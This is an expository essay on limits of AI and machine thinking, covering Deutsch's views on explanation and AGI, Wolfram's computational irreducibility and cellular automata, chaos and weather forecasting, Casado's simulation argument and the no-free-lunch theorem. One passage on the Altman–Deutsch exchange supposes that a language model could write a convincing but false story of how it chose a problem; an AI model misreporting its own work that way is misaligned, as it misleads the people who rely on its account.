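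Deutsch's main example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone and releases her under a marriage contract that magically compels her to return every year. When she does, her mother Demeter, goddess of the Earth, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which a report from Australia would have refuted. But nothing about the seasons requires a marriage contract. Deutsch makes up a version in which Persephone escapes and returns each spring for revenge, cooling Hades' realm with spring air and driving its heat up to the surface. This version fits the same facts but contradicts the original on almost everything else. Greeks who learned about Australia could also have saved the myth by changing it so that Demeter drives heat from her surroundings into the other hemisphere.

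The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. The explanation needs every one of its parts, and physicists have reasons unrelated to seasons for believing them. A surface tilted away from a source of heat receives less of it, and a spinning ball in space keeps pointing in the same direction. The tilt also explains why the sun climbs higher in summer, and it implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. If both hemispheres had summer at the same time, no small change to the theory could account for it.

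An explanation can be hard to vary and still be false. One example is the theory that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun. It also relies on something known independently, that heat weakens with distance, and it is hard to adjust. But it implies that the whole planet warms up at once, which observation refutes. For Deutsch, the proper role of experiments is to test theories of this kind, which their defenders can't easily alter to fit contrary results.

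Deutsch gives no measure of how hard an explanation is to vary. In an online discussion of the talk, *David Deutsch*, one reader took "hard to vary" to mean only that an explanation has no unnecessary details. Another answered that "everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary details but is still a bad explanation. The second reader seems right, since one can stretch that sentence to fit anything anyone does. But a programmer who wanted a machine to look for good explanations would need a more exact criterion than examples provide.

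### Induction and Bayesian updating

Deutsch follows Popper in rejecting induction, the supposed process of deriving theories from repeated experience by assuming that the future will be like the past. In the full version of the 2012 essay, he recalls seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with "19", and not being surprised when one began with "20". Readers on the forum LessWrong, in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, object that only a very stupid learner would fail to expect the change. A learner that had seen every year from 1900 to 1999 could notice that after 9 a digit returns to 0 and the digit to its left goes up by one, so it would expect 2000. People also learn about dates together with everything else they know about numbers.

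These are fair replies, but the better learner has to consider the carrying rule before it can find that the rule fits, and the data do not determine which rules to try. The same hundred years also fit the rule that the first two digits never change.

Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, his 2019 essay, makes a similar complaint about Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising one's confidence in a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e:

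P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the confidence in h beforehand, P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true, and P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose a Greek gives each of the two Persephone stories a probability of one half. Another cold winter changes nothing, because both stories predicted it. News of an Australian summer in the middle of the Greek winter has probability zero under both stories, so P(e) is zero and the formula requires a division by zero. A more careful Greek would have reserved some probability for "something else", and the news would move all her confidence there, but she would still have to think of the Earth's tilt herself, because the formula doesn't produce new explanations.

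Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation* also covers his work on a theorem that Popper and David Miller published in 1983. It concerns the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, rather than where hypotheses come from. Roll a die, and let h be "it is a six" and e be "it is even". Learning e raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. But h amounts to two statements taken together, "six or even" and "six or odd". The evidence proves "six or even", and it lowers the probability of "six or odd" from 2/3 to 1/3. In general the probability of "h or not e" falls by

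(1 − P(e)) · (1 − P(h | e))

which is never negative. Popper and Miller took "h or not e" to be the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and concluded that evidence never supports that part. The algebra is correct, but many philosophers reject this way of dividing up a hypothesis. A gambler who hears that the number is even still has good reason to put more money on six.

The complaint about new ideas also applies to Deutsch's own view. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) points out that a follower of Popper still has to choose which hypotheses to adopt from a very large or infinite number. Deutsch calls the missing ability creativity and does not claim to know how it works. His argument therefore shows that Bayesian updating is not a complete account of thinking, which a Bayesian can accept, but it does not show that a machine cannot produce hypotheses. The mathematician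 Ray Solomonoff devised a scheme that starts with every computable hypothesis. No program can carry it out in full, so the practical difficulty is finding the good hypotheses in a reasonable time.

### Whether any mind could understand what people cannot

Apes do not understand quantum mechanics, and the astronomer Martin Rees thinks that extraterrestrials might similarly understand things that people never could. Deutsch disagrees. He set out his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, and they come to roughly this:

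1. A brain is a universal computer, limited only by its speed and memory.
2. Technology can add as much speed and memory to a brain as any other thinking thing has.
3. So a person with such additions could run any program that another mind runs.
4. Creating and understanding explanations requires only the right kind of program, and people already have it.
5. So no mind can understand something that people are in principle unable to understand.

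If the additions are possible, the conclusion about running programs follows from the theory of computation. Deutsch's claim that people already have a program with unlimited reach is a conjecture, and his discussion of apes shows how much depends on it. He guesses that someone could transfer a human mind into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons, because the smaller memory would probably be enough. If so, apes already have nearly the right hardware but understand no physics, so universal hardware does not guarantee universal understanding. There may be a better program that could understand things the human program cannot, just as the human program can understand things the ape's cannot.

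In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch writes that if people lack only speed and memory, they can understand the world with the help of computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. But executing a computation is different from understanding it. Like the person in Searle's Chinese room, a child with an endless notebook and enough patience could carry out every step of a calculation in quantum theory without knowing what it was about. Even if the child and the notebook together understood quantum theory, the child still would not.

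Deutsch can reply that the extra hardware could become part of the mind, unlike a notebook. He asks Patel to imagine someone born without the part of the brain that produces love, or mathematical insight. An artificial part that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would give the person the missing ability. This is plausible, but it changes the claim to say that people could become beings who understand anything, and on Deutsch's account an ape could become one too.

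Deutsch gave another defence when Patel asked what could refute his view that every interesting problem has a solution. He said that no experiment could, because the view is philosophical, but that anyone who calls a problem insoluble must explain why. Without an explanation, the claim is no better than suggesting that a robot with a prepared script replaced Patel a minute ago. Mathematicians can explain why some statements are undecidable, but Deutsch thinks that even such limits would not put nature beyond understanding. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties, though they could make fewer predictions.

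As far as anyone knows, Deutsch is right that there is no good argument that any concept is beyond human reach. The burden of proof is therefore on people like Rees, but the lack of an argument does not prove that no such concept exists.

### Differences in human ability

Patel questions whether everyone is a universal explainer, since some people find simple tasks so hard. He cites a national survey in which 21–24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asks whether these adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing.

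Deutsch says yes, apart from people with damaged brains. He argues that a difficulty shared by 24% of the population must lie in the software, meaning ideas, interests and habits. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's work, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and nobody thinks his brain prevents him. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He says people who cannot read a driving licence are in effect members of another culture and would have to learn much more than a language.

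Patel then notes that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted at birth by different families correlate at about 0.8, which he says is about the correlation between the same person's scores on two different days. Deutsch replies that correlations are everywhere, and that twins share many things besides genes for intelligence. For example, some aspect of their appearance might lead both sets of parents to treat them the same way between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, even if neither the parents nor the researchers noticed what it was.

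This is a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standard, because an unknown trait with an unknown effect on parents is as easy to vary as the marriage contract in the Persephone myth. But he has a point about the rival account, since a correlation between genes and test scores also doesn't explain how genes make anyone better at the test.

But the twin figures do not refute his main claim. They describe how people differ when they grow up in ordinary families, and do not show that there is any idea a low scorer could never grasp, however much time and education she had. Deutsch also allows that genes can supply some of a person's initial software, which she may later change. The objection does show how little the claim implies in practice. If a person would need four hundred years to master a theory, her ability to understand it will never matter to her. Similarly, a machine could outdo people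 at all intellectual work just by being much faster. Deutsch expects people to use the same technology to speed up their own thinking, but Patel doubts this will be easy.

### Why Deutsch rejects training towards an objective

To train a program, an engineer needs a way for a computer to tell better results from worse ones. In chess this is easy, because the rules define checkmate. Deutsch writes that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to lines that are likely to win. A thinker could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting move or invent a different game. Chess programs play well because their designers have excluded such ideas.

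Deutsch argues that no one can define in advance what counts as success in a search for explanations. In a passage from the full 2012 essay, reproduced in the LessWrong thread, he imagines a customer who orders a program to explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If the customer could list the acceptable explanations, he would already have created them, and the program's answer would not be new.

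No one can list the kinds of knowledge a solution will need. In Joseph Walker's interview *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gave the example of electricity. If someone in 1900 had been asked how to generate enough of it to meet demand in 2000, they would not have mentioned the uranium atom. A machine built without the ability to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power.

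Pinker accepted this but asked why a machine's goals had to be as open as its knowledge. A thermostat has a goal, and people could give a machine the problem of finding a new cure or melody without giving it a desire for freedom. Deutsch answered that a creative machine working on electricity in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, chemistry and sunlight, and that it would have needed values to guide this choice, which it could change when they led nowhere. This is a good reason for a thinker to be able to revise its intermediate goals, but a weaker reason to think that it must be able to give up its original goal. A doctor may change her mind about every treatment she uses and still want her patients to recover. The electricity example does not establish Deutsch's claim that creativity and obedience contradict each other.

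Deutsch also rejects tests of thinking as targets for training. He argues that Turing's imitation game requires a judge who can already think, and that there is no reason to expect a program to be closer to being a person because it fools the judge for longer. He illustrates the problem of training independence of mind by imagining a school with compulsory lessons in disobedience and an end-of-term test that gives extra credit to pupils who don't turn up. A pupil who disobeys to pass the test is still doing as she was told. He concludes that programmers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, lists among his points that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

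### Whether training could still produce a thinker

Deutsch's account of human origins contains an apparent counterexample. Long before modern humans, he writes, people copied complicated behaviour, such as cutting a groove in a piece of wood and gathering dry kindling to put in it, which they could do only by guessing what the other person was trying to achieve. Natural selection favoured these people because they preserved useful knowledge, and for hundreds of thousands of years almost nobody invented anything. On his view, the ability to create explanations evolved because it helped people imitate their elders, and their descendants later used it to do physics.

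If selection for one thing can produce a mind that chooses its own problems, then a system trained on a fixed objective might still form objectives of its own. Deutsch asks whether programmers could evolve an AGI from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objects that the experiment would be immoral, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering, but he does not say that it would fail.

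Training differs from evolution in ways that may matter. Natural selection did not compare behavior with correct answers supplied in advance, and our ancestors lived among other people who were also guessing and inventing, so their problems changed as their abilities did. Engineers can reproduce these conditions only in part. But a language model learns from text in which people give, criticize and defend explanations, and a network that understood an explanation would predict the rest of the page better than one that did not. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces that ability.

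The dark-matter argument has a similar gap. Almost by definition, nobody can list new explanations in advance, but a programmer may be able to recognise a good one without knowing it beforehand, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku. One reader in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* proposes a program that generates hypotheses at random, works out their consequences and compares them with the data. Another replies that this is like a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. To search efficiently, the program would need to tell which of two wrong explanations was more promising. The first reader also says that creativity is just search, which a reply compares to saying that dark matter is just physics.

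It would not be enough for an explanation to agree with the data, since both Persephone stories do. The program would also have to reject explanations that were easy to vary, and nobody has a formula for that. Elton (2020) treats this as a research problem in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, and looks to science for ideas about how AI might extrapolate beyond its training data, as the best scientific theories do.

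Programs already do part of what Deutsch describes when their output can be checked automatically. A language model proposes a proof or a piece of code, a checker finds the errors, and the model uses them in its next attempt. The attempts are conjectures in the sense that nobody supplied them beforehand, and the checking is a form of criticism. But people usually choose the problem and decide what counts as success, and confirming a proof does not show whether the theorem explains anything. A model can also criticise its own draft, but the criticism may be no better than the draft.

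Scientists often have to judge theories without quick experimental confirmation. In his introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*, Patel recalls that Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the sun. The Athenians dismissed the idea because the stars should then appear to shift during the year, and they saw no shift. The stars do shift, but the movement was too small for anyone to measure until 1838. A program rewarded only for confirmed predictions would have learned to avoid the right answer for two thousand years. Astronomers accepted Aristarchus's idea long before 1838, so they must have had other ways of judging it. This supports Deutsch's doubts about reward, at least where the reward depends on the next experiment, but it does not show that a machine could not learn those other ways of judging.

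### The exchange with Sam Altman

Deutsch tends to trace apparent creativity in animals and machines to an outside source, which makes it hard to say what evidence would change his mind. Patel described a cat that climbed on to a countertop and jumped at a door handle, which it had never seen anyone do. Deutsch credited the sophisticated programs in the cat's genes. When Patel asked about a system that taught itself to make a fortune on the stock market, Deutsch credited whoever had the idea for it. Patel pointed out that programs such as AlphaZero start from an almost blank network, and Deutsch replied that this can work in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas. According to *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch's book holds that no behavioural test can identify an AGI, because an observer cannot tell how much of the knowledge the program created and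 how much was in its input.

Deutsch nevertheless agreed to something like a test on 24 September 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was speaking publicly in Berlin with the publisher Mathias Döpfner, who asked about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*. Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports that Döpfner then surprised Altman by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford. Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, which would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it*, the hypothetical model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and "why it decided to work on that". SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that when asked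 whether this would make the model an AGI, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes."

Deutsch conceded less than this may suggest, because Altman's question already included the story of the model's work. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He also says there that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that science begins when someone sees a problem. A correct theory of quantum gravity would not by itself show where the ideas came from, but the history of the work might show that the model had found the problem interesting for reasons of its own, tried explanations and discarded them.

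This is consistent with what he wrote in 2019, when he supposed, like Turing, that people will know an AGI when they see one. He denied only that this partial ability to recognise success would help anyone write the program.

Investigators would have to check the story, however, because a language model trained on many scientists' memoirs can write a convincing account of a choice it never made. They would have to compare the account with the model's training data, instructions and intermediate work. If OpenAI's staff had told it to work on quantum gravity, the choice of problem would have been theirs. Even that would not show that the model cannot think, because doctoral students can think and often get their problems from a supervisor. Windows Central raises a different doubt, that a model might solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. Deutsch could answer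 that anything able to create explanations in physics could create them in other subjects, but that relies on the same conjecture about universal explainers.

Deutsch does not seem to have concluded since then that language models are enough. On 30 July 2026 he led a discussion called "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence", in the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* series. He sees the limit as one of method, and in 2012 he found it plausible that researchers needed only one more idea to reach AGI, because so little DNA separates people from chimpanzees. A reader in the LessWrong thread replied that intelligence might require four abilities, of which chimpanzees already have three, in which case a program with only the fourth would not be intelligent.

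## Computational irreducibility and what no mind can predict

Wolfram asks what minds can predict, whereas Deutsch's argument is about what they can understand. Wolfram thinks that even someone who knows the exact rules of a process often has no quicker way to learn its outcome than to run it. His main examples are cellular automata, whose rules are so simple that the difficulty can't come from missing facts.

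### Two cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change colour in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from the current colours of the cells near it. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam invented these systems in the 1940s. Wolfram has studied the simplest kind in most detail, a single row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight ways to colour three cells, and a rule must give an outcome for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outcomes as binary digits. Programs draw each new row beneath the last, so the history of the row forms a picture.

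Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from one black cell, this produces a regular pattern of triangles within triangles. The pattern has a shortcut because its black cells match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle. Each number there is the sum of the two above it, and the sum is odd exactly when one of those two is odd. If the starting row is row 0, only every second cell in row n can be black. Counting those cells from the left edge of the triangle, starting at 0, cell k is black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things from n, is odd.

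The coefficient C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in n, so we can tell whether it is odd without computing it. In row 5 (101 in binary), for example, cell 4 (100) is black and cell 2 (010) is white, which agrees with C(5, 4) = 5 and C(5, 2) = 10. One million has 20 binary digits, so finding the colour of a cell in row one million takes about 20 comparisons, whereas running the automaton down to that row takes about a trillion cell updates.

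Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. The rule looks no more complicated than rule 90, but a single black cell produces a mostly irregular picture. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that one can write down row n of rule 90 directly in time proportional to n, while a simulation takes time proportional to n². Nobody has found a direct method for rule 30 or proved that none exists.

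### What irreducibility means exactly

Wolfram first defined a computationally irreducible process as one whose nth state nobody can find without going through all the earlier states. Zwirn and Delahaye object that this is too strict. A program could compute every row of rule 30 in mirror image and flip only the last one. It would reach the correct final row without producing the automaton's earlier rows, but it wouldn't be a real shortcut.

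Zwirn and Delahaye considered and rejected several other definitions of irreducibility. One would call an automaton irreducible if the shortest description of its nth row is longer than the shortest description of the number n. But an automaton that just adds a black cell at each end of the row can pass that test, and its rows are trivial to predict. Another uses the time it takes to generate each row from its shortest description. This cannot work for a process that only outputs 0 or 1, because a single digit has a short description and takes no time to print, however hard it was to compute. A third requires only that no program find every row faster than a simulation. Zwirn and Delahaye thought this captured the speed but not the idea that a program must follow roughly the same path as the simulation.

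*Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) gives a version of the definition they settled on. Let f(n) be the nth state. The function f is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) must first produce a series of intermediate results r₁, r₂, …, each close to the corresponding state f(i). "Close" means that another program can turn rᵢ into f(i) in time of order T(i)/i, where T(i) is the time the fastest step-by-step program needs to reach f(i). The conversion therefore takes no longer than roughly one average step. It follows that no program can find f(n) substantially faster than the best step-by-step program.

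Zwirn reports that nobody has proved any function meets this definition. Rule 110, another of the 256, is only a candidate. Zwirn's *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how one represents a problem.

Mathematicians have proved something weaker. Some functions take about n² log² n steps to compute, and no program can compute them in about n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye use this to show that nobody can greatly speed up a universal computer. If someone could, every program run on it would speed up too, including programs for those functions. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, so no shortcut as drastic as the one for rule 90 can work for every starting pattern. But such a shortcut might still exist for a particular starting pattern, such as a single black cell.

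### Computational equivalence

Wolfram's general argument for irreducibility rests on his principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost every process that is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram reasons that a scientist or an AI would have to be "infinitely smarter" than a system to predict its behavior in fewer steps than the system takes. If the principle is true, neither is, so they will usually have to do as much computation as the system does.

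The principle is a conjecture. The universality of rule 110 supports it, since few people would have expected so simple a rule to be capable of any computation at all. But even if the principle is true, irreducibility does not follow in every case, because two systems can compute the same things at very different speeds. Suppose someone sets up rule 110 to add two twelve-digit numbers by counting up one at a time. This could take a trillion rounds, whereas a child who adds in columns needs about a dozen small sums. The automaton is universal, but there is a shortcut to its result because the program it is running is wasteful.

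### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram also claims that every irreducible process has infinitely many pockets of reducibility, aspects that one can predict by a shortcut. One obvious pocket in Rule 30 is that the two outermost cells are black in every row, so anyone can give their colours in row one million. Wolfram thinks science is possible because scientists mostly study pockets of this kind, such as the pressure of a gas.

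In a 2004 paper, *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked systematically for pockets of reducibility. They divided a row into blocks of two, three or four cells and replaced each block with one black or white cell. They searched for another of the 256 rules that would correctly predict how the blocks change. They found one for 240 of the rules, including rule 110. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-reversed versions. Larger blocks might work for those too.

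Rule 146 shows how this works. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and has exactly one black neighbour. If we divide the row into blocks of three and count a block as black only when all three of its cells are, then after three steps a block is black exactly when it and the blocks on either side were black at the start. Each black region therefore loses one block from each end every three steps, so we can easily predict the black blocks at any later time. But from a random start, hardly any block is completely black after a few steps, and the blocks no longer reveal anything interesting about the cells. A pocket of reducibility like this is useful only when it lets us predict something we want to know.

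People may also find a pocket of reducibility only after a long time. Zwirn describes Langton's ant, an imaginary insect on a grid of squares that all start white. On a white square, it turns left, paints the square black and moves forward one square. On a black square, it turns right, paints the square white and moves forward one square. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it begins a pattern of 104 steps that it repeats forever, building a straight road. Anyone who has seen the road begin can use simple arithmetic to work out where the ant will be after a trillion steps. Someone who watched only the first 9,000 steps could easily have concluded that there was no shortcut.

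### Wolfram's tests of neural networks

In his 2024 essay, Wolfram asked whether AI, by which he mainly meant neural networks trained on examples, could find shortcuts that scientists had missed. He built a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers, and trained it on 32 million examples of one cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide. The network received the top half of each picture and had to predict the bottom half. It usually predicted simple behaviour correctly. Its predictions of complicated behaviour were often roughly right but wrong in detail, and small errors led to larger ones further down.

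Wolfram also trained a network to compress pictures of an automaton into two numbers and then reconstruct them, but the reconstructions were poor. He gave a network the starting positions and velocities of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, and asked for their paths. It did well on simple paths and worse on complicated ones. He took this as further evidence that the three-body problem is largely irreducible.

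His first experiment shows why that inference is weak. He trained small networks on part of a regular wave, like the motion of a weight on a spring, and asked them to continue it. They reproduced the part they had seen but could not continue it, even with more training or a larger network. The shape of the continuation depended mainly on the mathematical function Wolfram used inside the network. Yet a regular wave is highly reducible, since one formula gives its height at any time. A network can therefore fail on a process that has an easy shortcut, so failure on the three-body problem does not show that no shortcut exists. Wolfram himself thought that networks trained on many kinds of wave would succeed, although he regarded that as recognising something familiar.

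The size of the network matters too, because a network with 59 layers performs a fixed amount of computation for each picture, whereas an automaton can run for any number of steps. An AI that can write and run programs can simulate rule 30 perfectly, but it needs as much computation as anyone else. Wolfram acknowledges this, and says the question is whether AI can avoid doing that computation.

Wolfram concluded that AI will "inevitably and firmly" fail to solve all of science, because some questions require irreducible amounts of computation. He expected AI to be useful where a roughly right answer is enough, and to find pockets of reducibility that people have missed. Protein folding may be an example. Working out how proteins fold from basic physics was never practical, and Wolfram suspected that the networks that now predict their shapes have found regularities nobody knew about. He also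 said that better engineering might greatly improve on his results and could conceivably change his general conclusions.

His conclusion about science as a whole doesn't really depend on these experiments. If some outcomes take a trillion steps to find, no scientist, with or without AI, will learn them in fewer. The experiments are relevant to how many useful shortcuts networks can find, but a few small networks in 2024 are poor evidence about that.

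### Chaos and the weather

Irreducibility is easy to confuse with chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially, so a prediction eventually becomes worthless even if the forecaster has the right equations and an unlimited computer. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the usual formula for how far ahead one can predict:

T = (1/λ) · ln(δ/(Cε))

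Here ε is the error in the starting measurement, δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. Because of the logarithm, even large improvements in measurement extend the forecast only a little. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Extending it by twenty days requires measurements about a thousand times as accurate.

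A process can be chaotic and still have a shortcut. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. If the start is exactly 1/7, the sequence cycles through 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so the millionth step gives 2/7. But if someone measures the start as 0.143, the error of about 0.00014 doubles at every step, and after a dozen steps the prediction is useless. Rule 30 has the opposite difficulty. Its starting row is a single black cell, which can be known exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow.

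In *Intrinsic limits in science*, a note to his book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram suspects that the limits people attribute to chaos come from an incomplete analysis of the systems involved. He may be right about where the randomness originates, but this does not help a forecaster, who has to work with the measurements she has.

The weather is chaotic, and simulating it takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Wolfram thought that a network might learn typical weather patterns and piece them together, and that its success would depend on whether the things people care about, such as rain tomorrow, fall in a pocket of reducibility. That December, Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GenCast in *Nature*. They trained it on four decades of past weather to forecast the next fifteen days in twelve-hour steps. It produces many slightly different forecasts to show how likely each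 outcome is. It was more accurate than the leading system based on physical equations on 97% of 1,320 measures, and it produced each forecast in about eight minutes on one chip.

GenCast is therefore a shortcut, since it skips the many small time steps that a physical simulation has to take. Weather is still chaotic, so its forecasts spread apart the further ahead they go. But many plans depend only on the next few days, and its predictions are very useful for those.

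### Casado's argument from simulation

Irreducibility applies to people as much as to machines, so it cannot stop a machine from matching people. Human scientists learned about rule 30 by running it on a computer. The limit also does not prevent a machine from surpassing people, because it concerns how many steps a prediction takes, and a faster machine performs those steps sooner. Zwirn imagines beings who could run thousands of steps of an automaton in their heads almost at once. Langton's ant might not surprise them, but more complicated processes would. In a 2025 essay, *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram likewise expected larger minds to run into irreducibility.

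Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks the difficulty of simulation is a reason to doubt that AI could become much more powerful than people. He once worked on large physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, a June 2024 interview with Nathan Labenz, he argued that language models learn patterns in what people have written, and that people had already done the hard work of reducing a very complicated universe to simple concepts. He didn't believe that any dataset short of the universe itself could teach a model to predict the universe.

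Labenz asked about models trained directly on biological data instead of text. Casado agreed that these could discover things people don't know, but compared them to earlier simulations, which were accurate in narrow areas and useful only for a limited time. He said that knowing the laws is not enough, because there is not enough computing power to follow nonlinear systems for long. For example, when a heavy liquid rests on a lighter one and something disturbs them, they mix in turbulent shapes. Physicists have studied this for decades and know roughly what the shapes look like, but cannot predict them in detail. He added that AI does such work less efficiently than a program written for it.

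Shapira's *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities* introduces Casado with a quote from him, "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." Taken literally, this is plausible. A computer inside the universe has fewer parts than the universe, so it can't track every detail of everything, including itself, and also run ahead of events. But an AGI would not need to do that, just as people have built bridges and cured diseases without first simulating the universe.

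Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, first answered Casado in July 2024. He takes Casado to be saying that superintelligence is impossible because simulating even pieces of the universe is too hard. Shapira thinks Casado should instead analyse intelligence as the ability to hit very small, valuable targets in an enormous space of possibilities. A working vaccine is such a target, since almost every other arrangement of the same atoms would be useless. Someone looking for a vaccine needs to know which arrangements are worth trying, and can test whether they work by experiment.

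Labenz had similarly argued in the interview that people do well by looking at their surroundings and choosing a sensible next action, and that a machine that did this better than people would be powerful without simulating anything very complicated. Casado replied that a machine acting in the physical world has to simulate that world, because it must know what will happen if someone throws a rock at it or if it falls into water. The machine does need to predict the next few seconds, but after that it can look again, just as a sailor who can't predict next week's waves can still reach port by correcting her course.

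Casado is right about plans that allow no corrections. No intelligence could nudge the air today in a way that reliably produces a particular storm next year, because errors too small to measure would ruin the plan. This also limits how much a machine could learn without experiments. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* discusses a reader, Isaac King, who argued that AI could learn to solve real problems as it learned chess, because physics also has simple rules and a program could simulate the world and train on the results. But a chess program can play millions of exact games with little computation because a position has at most 32 pieces and each move changes only a few squares. A simulation of a new drug in a human body would have to leave out most of the details, and somebody would need to test whether they mattered.

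Casado told Labenz that he would change his mind if models could simulate nonlinear systems in ways that traditional programs cannot. GenCast, which appeared less than six months later, meets part of this test. It forecasts the weather, a nonlinear system, better than the leading traditional program and with far less computing. Casado could fairly say that he meant predicting the weather months ahead, which GenCast does not do, but no person can do that either.

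### Predicting a mind

Thinking may be irreducible. If so, nobody can predict a mind's conclusion with much less work than the mind does to reach it. No one has proved this, and much thinking can clearly be predicted with a shortcut, since people can often guess what a friend will order in a restaurant. Irreducibility is most plausible for thinking that produces new ideas, which Deutsch also considers unpredictable, though for different reasons.

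An outside observer with a faster computer could run an exact copy of the mind and read off the answer early, but the copy would still have to go through all the same thoughts, only sooner. The mind cannot run a complete copy of itself faster than it runs, because the copy would have to contain another copy making the same prediction, and so on without end. And if the mind did learn what it was going to decide, it could decide something else, much as the program D in the halting problem does the opposite of whatever H predicts.

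Ganguly argues that a reasoning machine cannot even work out, in general, how far ahead it can accurately predict chaotic systems. He only sketches a proof. His claim covers all possible environments at once, so a weather service can still learn how quickly its forecasts become inaccurate by comparing past forecasts with the actual weather.

People can similarly know some things about a mind without being able to predict its thoughts. A programmer who plays chess against her own program may be certain that it will beat her, but she can't say which moves it will make. If she could work them out in her head, she would play as well as it does. Engineers who build a machine to solve an open problem might also have good reason to expect it to succeed, but they would have to run the machine or solve the problem themselves to learn the solution.

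## Mathematical results on what any learner can achieve

Wolfram's limit applies even to someone who knows the exact rules of a process. A learner usually has to work out the rules from examples, and mathematicians have proved several results about how well any person or machine could do that.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a function assigns yes or no to each of three inputs, a, b and c. There are eight such functions. A learner finds out that the function assigns yes to a and no to b, and has to guess its answer for c. Only two of the eight functions fit these answers, and they differ on c, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true for every other pair of answers for a and b, so every rule for guessing c is right for exactly four of the eight functions. For example, the rule "c has the same answer as a" is right for four of them, and the opposite rule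 is right for the other four.

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to any number of inputs. If all functions are equally likely, every learner has the same average error on inputs it has not seen. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) also lists a version for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. All search methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring the options. Majumdar uses the theorem to reject the definition of AGI as a machine that can learn any task from data, since a learner that does well on some tasks must do badly on others.

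Nearly everything here depends on the assumption that all functions are equally likely. For example, a function that answers yes or no for every string of 20 binary digits has about a million possible inputs, so a table of its answers takes about a million bits. Fewer than one in 10^30 of such functions have a description more than 100 bits shorter than the table, so almost all of them have practically no pattern. If all of them are equally likely, earlier answers give no information about later ones, as with tosses of a fair coin, and people could not learn anything either.

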